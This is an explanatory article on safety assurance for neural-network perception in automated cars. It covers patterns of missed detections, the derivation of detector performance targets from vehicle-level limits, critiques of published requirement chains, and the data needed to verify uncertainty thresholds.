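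Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept this because the exact set of dangerous sequences is hard to describe once a tracker is involved, whereas "19 or more in 150" is easy to state and count. The broader pattern includes every dangerous sequence, so making it rare makes collisions at least as rare. They record the reasoning in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to its causes. Its entries are patterns over time instead of single events, and a separate kind of arrow shows where a broader pattern has replaced the exact one. However, a detector can exceed the limit through misses that would never have hurt anyone, and its developers may then spend months removing them.

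### Why the method stops at the network

The next step back would be to find every series of images that makes the detector miss the vehicle 19 times. The reasoning can't go further because the detector is a network and, unlike the planner and the tracker, has no written rules to reason about.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore treat the sensor and the network together as a source of errors, whose probability a team estimates by testing the detector rather than analysing it. The team collects recordings of approaches to stationary vehicles, sorts them by conditions such as weather and type of vehicle, runs the detector on them, and counts the approaches with 19 or more misses. It then multiplies the result for each condition by how often cars meet that condition on the road.

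STEAM helps to decide which conditions belong in these tests by sorting them according to whether they affect the sensor's input and whether they affect the harm that follows from hazardous behaviour. The presence of the stationary vehicle affects both. Its colour affects only the camera image, so it belongs in the detector's tests. Road friction does not change the camera image but does change the car's stopping distance, so it belongs in the braking model.

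To test whether misses follow one another, the team needs data from complete approaches. The usual data, such as a collection of 20,000 unrelated photographs, yield a miss rate per image but can't show this pattern. All 150 frames from one approach count as a single observation of it.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also depart from ISO 21448 by arguing that identifying triggering conditions may be neither feasible nor necessary for assuring safety. Some misses have no identifiable cause. To confirm a suspected cause, engineers might need a second image that differs only in that condition, and they may be unable to make one. They can still measure the miss rate without knowing the causes, and if the test recordings include enough ordinary stationary cars, that rate will include misses like that of the grey hatchback.

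The argument works for estimating risk, provided the recordings resemble the approaches that cars will make on the road. It works less well for reducing risk, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that knowing the cause of a weakness can help correct it. Teams also still need conditions to sort the recordings, and MoSAFE uses known triggering conditions for this.

### The same miss rate, spread out or bunched together

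A miss rate per frame does not determine how often the pattern occurs. In a hypothetical example, not taken from MoSAFE, a detector with a miss rate of 5 per cent misses the vehicle in 7.5 of 150 frames on average, well under 19.

If each frame is independent of the others, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution. The chance of 19 or more misses in 150 frames is the sum of C(150, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(150−k) for k from 19 to 150, where C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the frames. This comes to 0.00019, or about one approach in 5,200.

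Now suppose the misses all occur together, so the detector finds the vehicle either in every frame of an approach or in none. The miss rate per frame is still 5 per cent, but in one approach in 20 the detector now misses the vehicle in all 150 frames. The pattern is 260 times as frequent as with independent frames.

The pattern can be even more frequent than this. If each affected approach had exactly 19 misses, the same average of 7.5 misses per approach could produce the pattern in 39 per cent of approaches.

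| How the misses fall, at 5 per cent per frame | Share of approaches with 19 or more misses |
|---|---|
| Each frame independent | 0.019 per cent |
| All frames of an approach or none | 5 per cent |
| In separate one-second blocks of ten frames | 17 per cent |
| Exactly 19 in each affected approach | 39 per cent |

Not every occurrence of the pattern leads to a collision, and the tracker now makes a great difference. With one-second blocks, most of the 17 per cent would be harmless, because a tracker that bridges nine frames lets through only one missed frame from each separate block. Even with two blocks in a row, the car would lose only 1.1 seconds of braking. When the detector misses the vehicle throughout the approach, the tracker has no track to continue, and the car hits the vehicle at full speed in one approach out of 20.

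Once the tracker has registered the vehicle, it drops the vehicle only after ten misses in a row. If misses were independent from frame to frame, this would happen in about one approach in 70 billion, and a detector with a 5 per cent miss rate would be more than good enough here. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from misses that occur together.

Missed detections are likely to repeat across consecutive frames. At 15 metres per second the car moves 1.5 metres between frames, so each image closely resembles the one before it, and a network with frozen weights will often repeat its error. A low sun or an unusual trailer stays in view throughout the approach. Some detectors do miss an object in one frame and detect it in the next, nearly identical one, but for a car with a good tracker this is less dangerous than repeated misses.

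Aviation engineers face the same problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a warning system for taxiing aircraft, in which a neural network looks for no-entry signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The software confirms a sign when the network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. Treating the images as independent, Pai derives a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent per image.

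At that rate, if misses were independent, the software would overlook about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit. If they all occurred together, it would overlook one in 10, which is 500 times the limit.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, so the assumption of independence does not hold. He defends it as a way to set requirements, not to verify them, and says that engineers must verify the system with data in which the images depend on one another. This is sound as long as they also test the system against the requirement for whole sequences (2 in 10,000), which Pai keeps alongside the limit of 10 per cent per image. A supplier given only the per-image limit could meet it with a network that makes the warning system fail.

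### What the example leaves out

The worked example assumes that the car has exact measurements of its own speed and, whenever it detects the other vehicle, of the distance to it. It also assumes that the software reacts instantly, and it covers a single scenario. Czarnecki and Kuwajima relax each of these assumptions to some extent.

They model errors in speed or distance as braking that is too weak throughout the approach. If the planner always calculates 14 per cent too little braking, the car still stops less than 2.5 centimetres beyond its target. Even with half the braking it needs, the car overshoots by less than 2 metres, which is under half of the 5-metre gap. The planner keeps recalculating, so it makes up the shortfall by braking harder towards the end. To cause the 14 per cent error, the car would have to underestimate its speed by about 7 per cent throughout the approach. A moderate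 but sustained error is thus much less dangerous than two seconds of no detection at the wrong time.

Both kinds of error can occur together, so the team has to recalculate the bands for lost braking with the largest speed error it will tolerate. If both hazardous errors are rare and independent, it can add their probabilities and ignore the case where both happen. Independence is plausible for speed, which comes from sensors such as wheel encoders. It would be much harder to defend for distance, because the detector that misses a vehicle in one frame also supplies the distance in the next.

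Czarnecki and Kuwajima used WISE-ADS, the driving software of a research car at the University of Waterloo, to include reaction time and check the model as a whole. WISE-ADS detects objects in lidar data with a neural network and uses conventional software for tracking and planning. They adjusted the model's delays and braking rates to match this system, in which the approach lasts 56 frames. The adjusted model implied that 16 missed frames were safe, because the tracker would bridge 9 of them and the planner could do without the other 7.

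They then ran the real software in a detailed simulator and deleted the stationary vehicle from the detector's output for consecutive frames, at the worst moment according to the model. They ran each setting 100 times. Deleting the vehicle from 23 frames caused no collisions, deleting it from 24 caused collisions in 17 per cent of the runs, and deleting it from 27 caused a collision in every run. The model's estimate was too cautious by seven frames, mainly because the software accelerated less during the gap than they had assumed in the model. For this car, they defined the hazardous error pattern as 24 or more misses in 56 frames.

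The sharp rise between 23 and 27 frames is good evidence that a threshold exists and that the model describes the right mechanism. The choice of 24 is less secure than 16 would have been, because it rests on the simulator instead of the proof. At 23 frames, 100 runs produced no collisions, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The experiment also took the worst moment from the model, so it could not reveal a worse one that the model leaves out. The 500 runs took only 7.5 hours on a desktop computer, however, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima expect they would have needed orders of magnitude more without the model as a guide.

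They also modelled five other scenarios, such as a slower vehicle merging in front and a failure to give way at a junction. In some of these, a useful pattern includes only consecutive errors, or only those at the start. They checked only the interrupted braking scenario against real software and left steering errors to later research.

Working back from the planner to the tracker to the detector requires outputs that an engineer can interpret, and an end-to-end system may not have them. The first half of the method still applies there, because 1.97 seconds without braking is dangerous whatever kind of software controls the vehicle.

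### Related work since the method appeared

MoSAFE appears to have had little published use by other teams since 2025, but related ideas have appeared in several places. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) takes its scenario of a stopped car ahead from *The missing link*. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The study then develops a monitor for the detector and classes any miss within a defined region ahead of the automated car as hazardous. This criterion is far stricter than requiring 14 consecutive misses, which makes sense for a monitor that has to warn before the run is complete, but counting its warnings would greatly overstate the number of dangerous approaches.

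The limit varies between scenarios. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates a car following another on a highway while an attacker interferes with its lidar. When the vehicle in front vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the car crashed in 27.3 per cent of the runs. A gap a fifth as long as the one in the braking example could therefore cause a crash, partly because the car's controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared, similar to the discarded history in the Tempe collision. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. In the basic MoSAFE example, braking resumes as soon as the vehicle is back in the list, so its limit would be too optimistic for this controller.

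In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) start from the errors instead of the collision. They score each missed object by the hardest braking it would require, a quantity close to the required braking in MoSAFE. On two public driving datasets, between 65 and 93 per cent of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. This supports the claim that most errors are harmless, although the share depends on the threshold. They recommend using the scores to find errors worth studying, not to replace tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives.

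They score false detections separately, by how much speed the car loses to an object that is not there. The duration of a false detection matters too. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated how long one must last to cause a serious rear-end collision at 130 km/h, if the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared in response. A one-second false detection causes such a collision only when the driver behind is following at less than 20 metres. In their recordings of German motorway traffic, shorter false detections had no noticeable consequences.

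For missed detections, Oboril and colleagues use a simpler model than MoSAFE. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a collision. This is valid only if errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. The analyst must also decide what counts as one error. If a detector misses a vehicle in 19 consecutive frames, the analyst could count 19 errors or one, and the predicted collision rate would differ by a factor of 19.

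## Turning a hazard into a number the detector must meet

A hazardous error pattern specifies which runs of missed frames are dangerous, but not how often a car may have one. That limit has to come from the vehicle's acceptance criterion. Perception developers can't test a detector against a limit on collisions, so they need a performance target, which is a measurable limit on the detector derived from the limit on the whole vehicle.

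Few teams have published such a derivation. Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* that the latest standards for automated driving require quantitative as well as qualitative acceptance criteria, and that deriving suitable criteria for the learned function is a challenge. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) report in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that they still found little work that systematically derived requirements for learned components and traced them back to the system.

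### Dividing the vehicle's limit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer accepts one collision with a stationary vehicle per 100 million kilometres, and that a car comes up behind one every 1,000 kilometres. That allows one collision in 100,000 approaches. The detector, the planner and the brakes can each cause the collision alone, so their shares of this allowance cannot add up to more than the whole. If the team gives the detector half, the hazardous error pattern may occur in at most one approach in 200,000.

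If a second sensor acts as a backup and fails independently of the detector, the shares multiply instead. If the backup fails to stop the car in one approach out of 100, the detector can be allowed to produce the pattern in one approach out of 2,000. But if the same road spray makes both sensors fail, that target is up to 100 times too loose.

Pai's limit of 10 per cent missed images for the no-entry-sign warning system comes from a complete division of this kind. Aviation guidance allows a failure of "minor" severity about once in 1,000 flight hours. An earlier safety assessment of the system allowed 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights, then halved that rate because it assumed two signs per flight. Pai calculates a limit of 12.4 per cent from the resulting 2 in 10,000, and the binomial distribution gives the same figure. He rounds it down to 10 per cent to leave a margin, and restates the limit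 as a recall (the share of real objects that a detector finds) of at least 0.9.

### Splitting the miss rate by condition

*The missing link* calls the step between the vehicle's limit and the detector's test results a linking argument. *The missing link* starts from a limit on crashes caused by misperception and divides it among driving scenarios, with a remainder for scenarios that nobody has listed. Within each scenario, the crash probability is a product of three terms:

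crash probability = exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the scenario occurs. The misperception rate is how often the hazardous pattern occurs in that scenario, and the crash rate is how often the pattern then ends in a crash. Replacing the detector mainly changes the misperception rate. The researchers split this rate over "perception-only conditions", such as the light or a vehicle's colour, which affect the detector but not how the car needs to drive. If S is the scenario, M the hazardous pattern and C₁, C₂ and so on are the conditions, then

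P(M | S) = Σⱼ P(M | S, Cⱼ) × P(Cⱼ | S)

The conditions must not overlap and must together cover the whole scenario, so one of them is always the case where no special condition applies. For the detector that missed more vehicles in low sun, the sum is 0.02 × 1/200 + 0.98 × 1/10,000 = 0.000198, or about one miss in 5,000 approaches. A team has to measure the miss rates itself, but it can get the frequency of low sun from a weather service and the share of white vehicles from sales statistics.

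The researchers applied the argument to a lidar detector in a car driving at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car. A crash would require the detector to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of 55 frames. They tested the detector on KITTI, a public dataset recorded in a small German city, and included one special condition, a crowded scene, which they defined as more than ten objects within 40 metres.

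| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| Upper limit on the miss rate (99 per cent confidence) | 6.7 per cent | 11.0 per cent |
| Approaches with 14 or more misses, at that limit | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3 per cent | 4.3 per cent |
| Contribution per million approaches | 11 | 89 |

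The total is 100 hazardous patterns per million approaches. The researchers cautiously assume that every such pattern ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, which gives an upper limit of 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in about 126 hours of driving. The actual rate could be lower, but no manufacturer could use this limit to justify releasing a car.

Although the detector missed slightly fewer vehicles in crowded scenes, these scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the total because three misses in 67 frames leave the true rate very uncertain. If 1,479 crowded frames had given the same 4.5 per cent miss rate, the total would have fallen to about a ninth of its value. The formula is useful for identifying the recordings that would reduce the limit most. The researchers' approximation is too optimistic with so few misses. An exact calculation puts the upper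 limit for crowded scenes at about 15 per cent instead of 11, which makes the total about 16 times as high.

The researchers also treat each frame as independent in their calculation. They consider this appropriate for typical cars but acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in every later frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of that kind, such cars would add 1,000 hazardous patterns per million approaches, ten times the published total.

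### From 10⁻⁸ per hour to a precision of 0.995

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start with a whole vehicle and derive figures that a machine-learning developer can test. Their example is a lane-centring function on a US highway. A neural network finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at 31 metres per second (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide, so it has 0.95 metres to spare on each side when centred.

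1. For the vehicle, the probability of leaving the safe drivable area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
2. For perception, the error in the car's sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. The permitted probability of violating this is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, just under half of the vehicle's budget. The tracker may also bridge gaps in detection for at most 0.94 seconds.
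3. For the detector, the share of frames with a missed or false marking must be at most 0.027. It must also produce fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detected marking.
4. For the network itself, accuracy must be at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995. Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct, including correct reports that there is no marking. Precision is the share of reported markings that are real.

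The limits of 0.94 seconds and 94 frames imply a camera that records 100 frames a second. The 143 frames therefore last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

### Recalculating the published figures

Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full technical derivations to a later paper, but they give enough detail to check several steps. The figure of 0.027 comes from a growth model in which each error makes the next one more likely. They assume a starting error rate P and a growth factor of 1.05, and they require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The figure reproduces if frame number i, counting from 0, is wrong with probability P × 1.05ⁱ, and one multiplies all 143 probabilities:

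P¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The exponent 10,153 is the sum of the whole numbers from 0 to 142, and solving for P gives 0.02698, which rounds to the published value. However, the modeled probability of an error passes 1 at the 76th frame and reaches 27.5 at the last one, which is impossible. Capping the probability at 1 raises the permitted error rate to 0.243, nine times as high.

Other assumptions about how errors follow one another give very different limits for the same safety target:

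| Assumption | Permitted share of wrong frames |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 86 per cent |
| Errors become 5 per cent more likely with each frame, up to certainty | 24 per cent |
| The same growth without an upper limit, as published | 2.7 per cent |
| An error in one frame lasts for all 143 | 0.00000006 per cent |

The permitted error rate depends almost entirely on the assumed growth factor, although it appears to follow from the vehicle's figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Relaxing the safety target from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to one in 1,000 raises the permitted rate only from the published 0.027 to 0.030. Lowering the growth factor from 1.05 to 1.04 raises it to 0.053, and increasing the factor to 1.06 lowers it to 0.014.

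The target of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ is also unexplained. An hour contains about 2,500 stretches of 143 frames. If each stretch can fail with that probability, the total failure rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about 320 times the perception budget in step 2.

The growth model does not cover errors that are certain to persist. Shahbeigi and colleagues say that developers must eliminate these errors and repeat the safety process after any reproducible failure found in validation. A frozen network normally repeats its errors on replayed images, so this rule, taken literally, would require them to repeat the process after every miss.

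The accuracy requirement doesn't follow from the error limit. Shahbeigi and colleagues state that an error rate of 0.027 implies an accuracy of at least 0.973, yet they require only 0.889, which permits four times as many errors. They explain that they balanced the stricter figure against safeguards in the architecture and results from offline validation, and they call 0.889 a "practical lower bound", but they don't show the calculation. A tracker that bridges gaps could justify a looser target, but the team would have to state how many errors it compensates for. A network with an accuracy of 0.90 would meet the published requirement but exceed the error limit it is supposed to enforce. That network would satisfy the version of the growth model that stops at 1, but the researchers don't use that version.

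The recall and precision figures don't follow from the stated limits either. The study limits the share of frames without a detection to 0.798 so that 94 such frames in a row are sufficiently rare. This figure can be reproduced, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, but only without a growth factor. The study therefore treats frames as independent here, though not when it limits errors.

At least 0.202 of the frames must then contain a detection. If the permitted errors, 0.027 of frames, are all misses, the lowest possible recall is 0.202 / 0.229 = 0.882. If they are all false detections, the lowest possible precision is 0.175 / 0.202 = 0.866. The published values, 0.910 and 0.995, are stricter and must depend on another condition. A recall of 0.910 would also exceed the error limit on a road where every frame shows a marking, because the network would miss the marking in 9 per cent of frames,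 more than three times the permitted 2.7 per cent.

Finally, the study requires the mean squared error of the detected markings to be less than 0.66 metres. But squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is over the limit in step 2. To keep the typical error below 0.66 metres, the mean squared error must be below 0.44 square metres.

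These problems do not make the approach wrong. Shahbeigi and colleagues wrote the chain down, so anyone can check it, and most of its requirements are in a form that a developer can test. But a team should not copy 0.889 or 0.995 into its own specification as though the vehicle's safety target required them.

### Why average accuracy is a poor measure of safety

Accuracy depends heavily on what the test data contain. If a stationary vehicle appears in 500 of 10,000 frames, a detector that never reports anything has an accuracy of 0.95 and a recall of zero. Shahbeigi and colleagues add recall and precision to guard against such imbalance, but those measures also give all misses equal weight and all false detections equal weight.

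The harm an error can cause depends on where it occurs. Shahbeigi and Hawkins note that missing a speed-limit sign matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one. In the lane-centring study, a false marking farther away than the real one is less dangerous than a closer one, which can make the car steer out of its lane. Shahbeigi and colleagues say this difference should influence the thresholds, but their precision requirement counts both errors equally.

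One remedy is to weight each kind of error by its expected harm. The table compares two detectors on 10,000 scenes, with invented numbers.

| Error | Weight | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a van parked behind a barrier | 0 | 150 | 20 |
| Misses a vehicle in the lane, far ahead | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Misses a vehicle in the lane, close ahead | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Reports a vehicle in an empty lane, with a car close behind | 20 | 8 | 10 |
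| Total errors | | 200 | 60 |
| Weighted total | | 400 | 1,220 |

Detector B is more accurate, at 99.4 per cent against 98 per cent, but its errors are about three times as harmful, so a developer who chose by accuracy would choose the more dangerous detector.

*The missing link* uses the simplest weights, one for a hazardous error and zero for a harmless one. In its braking case, the measure counts only frames in which the detector misses the vehicle directly ahead, regardless of errors on other objects. With finer weights, someone has to judge how many needless emergency stops are as bad as one missed vehicle. Finer weights also depend on the rest of the car, because if the planner brakes earlier, missing a vehicle at a distance does more harm and missing it later does less.

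A single weighted total can also hide an increase in one kind of error when another kind decreases. If detector A missed three close vehicles instead of two and reported three false ones instead of eight, its total would still be 400. To prevent such trade-offs, a team can set a separate limit for each hazard. *The missing link* sets separate limits for scenarios and suggests running parallel arguments for different levels of severity.

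### The dispute over probabilities

STPA's four steps assign no probabilities. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson explains why she distrusts probability estimates. A risk matrix is a grid on which engineers rate an event by its severity and likelihood, and she considers likelihood "impossible to predict with any accuracy". Engineers estimate it from past systems, but new systems use more software and newer designs, and people change how they use a system over time. Software is "pure design" and does not wear out, so installing a second copy does not help. She attributes almost all accidents involving software to flawed requirements, which careful programming does not correct.

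Leveson supports this with two defence projects in which STPA results could be compared with the official risk assessment. Engineers assessing a Black Hawk helicopter had rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, relying on redundant hardware and rigorous software development. STPA found realistic and relatively likely scenarios for every specific failure that the assessment had dismissed as improbable. In the other project, a naval vessel went into service on the basis of its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson says the accident "sounds like" a scenario from the STPA analysis, which the project had ignored.

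She calls this evidence anecdotal, and it comes from the method's developer, but her diagnosis is specific enough to be useful. In her account, the official probabilities were low because the engineers had left out flawed software requirements and some human behaviour, and engineers who assess failures one at a time usually assume the failures are independent. The same assumption produced the most optimistic figure in the table of permitted errors above.

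Safety requirements are still often written as reliability figures. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, Leveson quotes one that limits inadvertent braking of all wheels late in an aircraft's take-off run to fewer than 5 in a billion flights. The lane-centring study's figure of 10⁻⁸ per hour is the same kind of requirement.

SOTIF practitioners answer that Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires them to estimate likelihood. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore express safety requirements for an AI component as upper limits on how often its hazardous error patterns occur.

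Pai deals directly with the objection that software does not fail at random. He notes that aviation's software guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process. He also accepts that the input fully determines a frozen network's output, but some inputs are more common than others, so he defines the network's probability of failure as the combined frequency of the inputs it gets wrong:

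P(failure) = Σₓ e(x) × P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of meeting input x, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. This definition does not require the software to wear out or behave randomly.

Leveson's objection still applies to P(x), which describes a particular place and period rather than the network. In the low-sun example, if the car moved to a region where the sun was low on 6 per cent of approaches instead of 2, its overall miss rate would roughly double, from 0.000198 to 0.000394, with no change to the software. Pai acknowledges that the rate is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable.

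Leveson's case is strongest against figures nobody has measured, such as a growth factor of 1.05 or assumed independence between sensors, and much weaker against a miss rate counted on suitable recordings. Every detector will miss some vehicles, so no detector could meet a requirement never to miss one. Without miss rates, a team would also have no basis for preferring a detector that misses one vehicle in 10,000 to one that misses one in 200.

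As a substitute, Leveson suggests rating likelihood by the strength of the potential controls against a hazard. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis she supervised, uses the effectiveness of mitigations as a proxy for probability. This makes sense early in a project, when there is no detector to test. A team could reasonably judge that a separate braking system with its own lidar is a stronger control against a missed trailer than a warning in the manual. But to decide whether that control is strong enough, the team would need to know the rate at which the lidar also misses the trailers that the camera misses.

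## Showing that the number holds in each condition and in situations nobody listed

A test result describes only the recordings the detector was tested on. Once a team has derived a performance target from the vehicle's acceptance criterion, it still has to show that the detector meets that target in rain and at long range, not just on average. It also needs evidence about situations nobody on the team has thought of.

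### Rejecting uncertain detections

A detector can meet a limit on wrong detections by discarding its most uncertain detections before they reach the planner. Patel and Jung (2026) studied this approach for a lidar car detector in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Their detector is an ensemble of four neural networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The software forms a detection only if at least three of the networks report a car in roughly the same place. It then computes one of two uncertainty indicators for that detection. The spatial indicator rises as the networks' boxes overlap less, and the existence indicator rises as their average confidence falls. The software rejects the detection if the indicator is above a threshold.

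Patel and Jung count a detection as wrong if it does not sufficiently overlap a car that annotators marked. For each frame, they calculate the share of accepted detections that are wrong, and their target limits the average of this share over all frames. They choose the threshold with a procedure called Learn then Test, which starts with the strictest threshold and moves to looser ones, testing each time whether the recorded frames rule out an average above the limit. It stops at the first threshold that fails the test and keeps the one before it. If the frames are independent draws from one distribution, the procedure has at most a 5 per cent chance of choosing a threshold whose average exceeds the limit.

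The guarantee therefore covers only driving with the same mix of distances, weather and places as the recordings. It can fail when that mix changes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a threshold accepts 90 per cent of correct detections and 5 per cent of wrong ones. At short range, where 900 of 1,000 detections are correct, it accepts 810 correct and 5 wrong ones, so 0.6 per cent of the accepted detections are wrong. At long range, where 500 of 1,000 are correct, it accepts 450 correct and 25 wrong ones, so 5.3 per cent are wrong. The threshold separates correct from wrong detections equally well at both ranges, but it keeps wrong detections below 1 per cent of those accepted only at short range.

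Patel and Jung identify three other changes that can break the limit. The indicator may become worse at separating correct from wrong detections. Its values may all shift up or down, so the same threshold accepts a different share of detections. The wrong detections may also be concentrated in frames with few other detections, where each one counts for more in the average.

### Moving a threshold to another condition

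To test how often this happens, Patel and Jung chose thresholds in one condition and used them unchanged in another. They moved thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained ensemble. Before computing any outcome, they fixed three target limits of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, and added looser limits of 5 and 10 per cent for exploration. In the new condition, they calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average share of wrong detections. The test has three outcomes:

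| Outcome | Confidence interval | What the team does next |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely within the limit | Uses the threshold there, provided that enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Entirely above the limit | Chooses another threshold, restricts the operational design domain, or adds a safeguard after the detector |
| Not determined | Includes the limit | Records more data and treats the condition as unverified |

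If no threshold passes in the first condition, there is none to transfer, and Patel and Jung record "no threshold selected". This happened in every case at 0.1 and 0.01 per cent.

Counting each frame as independent evidence led to a decision, applicable or not applicable, in 168 of 240 cases. The 240 cases are 48 threshold transfers, each repeated on five random divisions of the same recordings. At the 1 per cent limit, only one transfer failed on all five divisions, that of a spatial indicator threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. Two transfers to a different distance failed on some divisions, but none to different weather did. At the exploratory limit of 10 per cent, transfers to far distance or rain failed on at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator.

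The table shows what changed in four of the failed transfers. AUROC, a common measure of how well an indicator works, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Transfer | Share of all detections that are wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34 to 76 per cent | 0.915 to 0.845 |
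| Near to far, nuScenes | 19 to 51 per cent | 0.729 to 0.655 |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 33 to 42 per cent | 0.844 to 0.856 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 35 to 55 per cent | 0.749 to 0.905 |

In the last two rows, AUROC rose but the thresholds failed. A team that checked only AUROC in rain would have concluded correctly that its indicator still worked, but wrongly that its threshold was still valid.

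The experiment does not show that rain caused the failures, because the rain recordings also differ from the others in location and traffic. Changing the dataset introduces even more differences, since each dataset has a different sensor and a separately trained detector, so Patel and Jung include that change as a control. For a safety case, the cause matters less than the fact that a threshold chosen on one set of recordings can exceed its limit on another.

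A team can choose a separate threshold for each condition, but then the car has to recognise the condition while driving. It can estimate distance from the detected box, but to detect rain it needs a sensor, which may be wrong. A single threshold strict enough for every condition avoids this problem but rejects more correct detections in easy conditions.

### What the planner no longer receives

The thresholds that passed at the 1 per cent limit kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. A frame with no accepted detections has no wrong ones and counts as zero in the average, so a threshold that rejects everything meets any limit.

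Transferring thresholds between conditions is not the main cause of these losses, because even thresholds that Patel and Jung chose and used in the same condition kept a median of at most 33 per cent of correct detections. About a third of the nuScenes ensemble's detections were wrong, and the researchers had trained its networks for only about half the usual number of passes through the data. A better detector would probably keep more correct detections at the same limit.

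When a car approaches a stationary vehicle, rejecting a correct detection has the same effect as missing the vehicle. On nuScenes, the ensemble matched only 40 per cent of the annotated cars before it applied any threshold. If a threshold then kept 29 per cent of those matches, the planner would receive detections of about 12 per cent of the annotated cars. It would rarely brake unnecessarily, but it would often hit obstacles.

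Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of annotated cars that must reach the planner. Making one target easier to meet makes the other harder, and a detector has to meet both with the same threshold. Rejection cannot help with the second target, since it only removes entries from the list. For braking, the team would still have to count hazardous error patterns over whole approaches.

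### How many recordings a limit requires

The smallest amount of data that can show that a detector meets a limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose the true error rate is exactly the limit α, and the team tests n independent cases. The chance that all of them are free of errors is (1 − α)ⁿ. If the team wants at most a probability δ of being misled by such a lucky run, it needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

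The inequality changes direction in the second step because ln(1 − α) is negative. For a limit α of 1 per cent and a δ of 5 per cent, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so 299 cases are needed. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 cases. At this δ, the number of cases is approximately 3/α.

Patel and Jung need one dataset to choose a threshold and another to test it. They halve δ for the test because a two-sided interval can be wrong in either direction.

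| Limit | Cases needed to choose a threshold | Cases needed to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 36 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 3,688 |

These are minimums for a detector that makes no errors in the sample. If each case either passes or fails, a single error raises the minimum from 299 to 473. Lowering δ from 5 to 1 per cent, to be more certain, raises the 299 only to 459, but a limit ten times as strict needs ten times the data.

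By the same formula, the team would need about 600,000 independent approaches without a hazardous error pattern to show that it meets the limit of one in 200,000 from the earlier invented example. If a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle every 1,000 kilometres, that means 600 million kilometres of ordinary driving. The team can collect approaches faster by seeking them out, but then it has to show that they resemble the ones customers will meet.

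### Forty frames of one car

The formula requires independent cases, but frames from one recording are not independent. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and has annotated frames half a second apart, so one parked car can appear in up to 40 frames from nearly the same position. Since misses tend to repeat from frame to frame, the team learns little more from 40 misses of that car than from one. If the team divides the frames at random, it may also use one frame to help choose the threshold and an almost identical one to test it. ISO/PAS 8800 lists the same fault between training and test data as a lack of independence.

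Survey statisticians correct for correlation within groups of observations by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same recording. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames from 150 recorded scenes, or about 40 per scene. With no correlation, the frames count as 6,019 independent cases. A correlation of 0.1 reduces this to about 1,200, a correlation of 0.5 to about 290, and a correlation of 1 to 150, or one case per scene.

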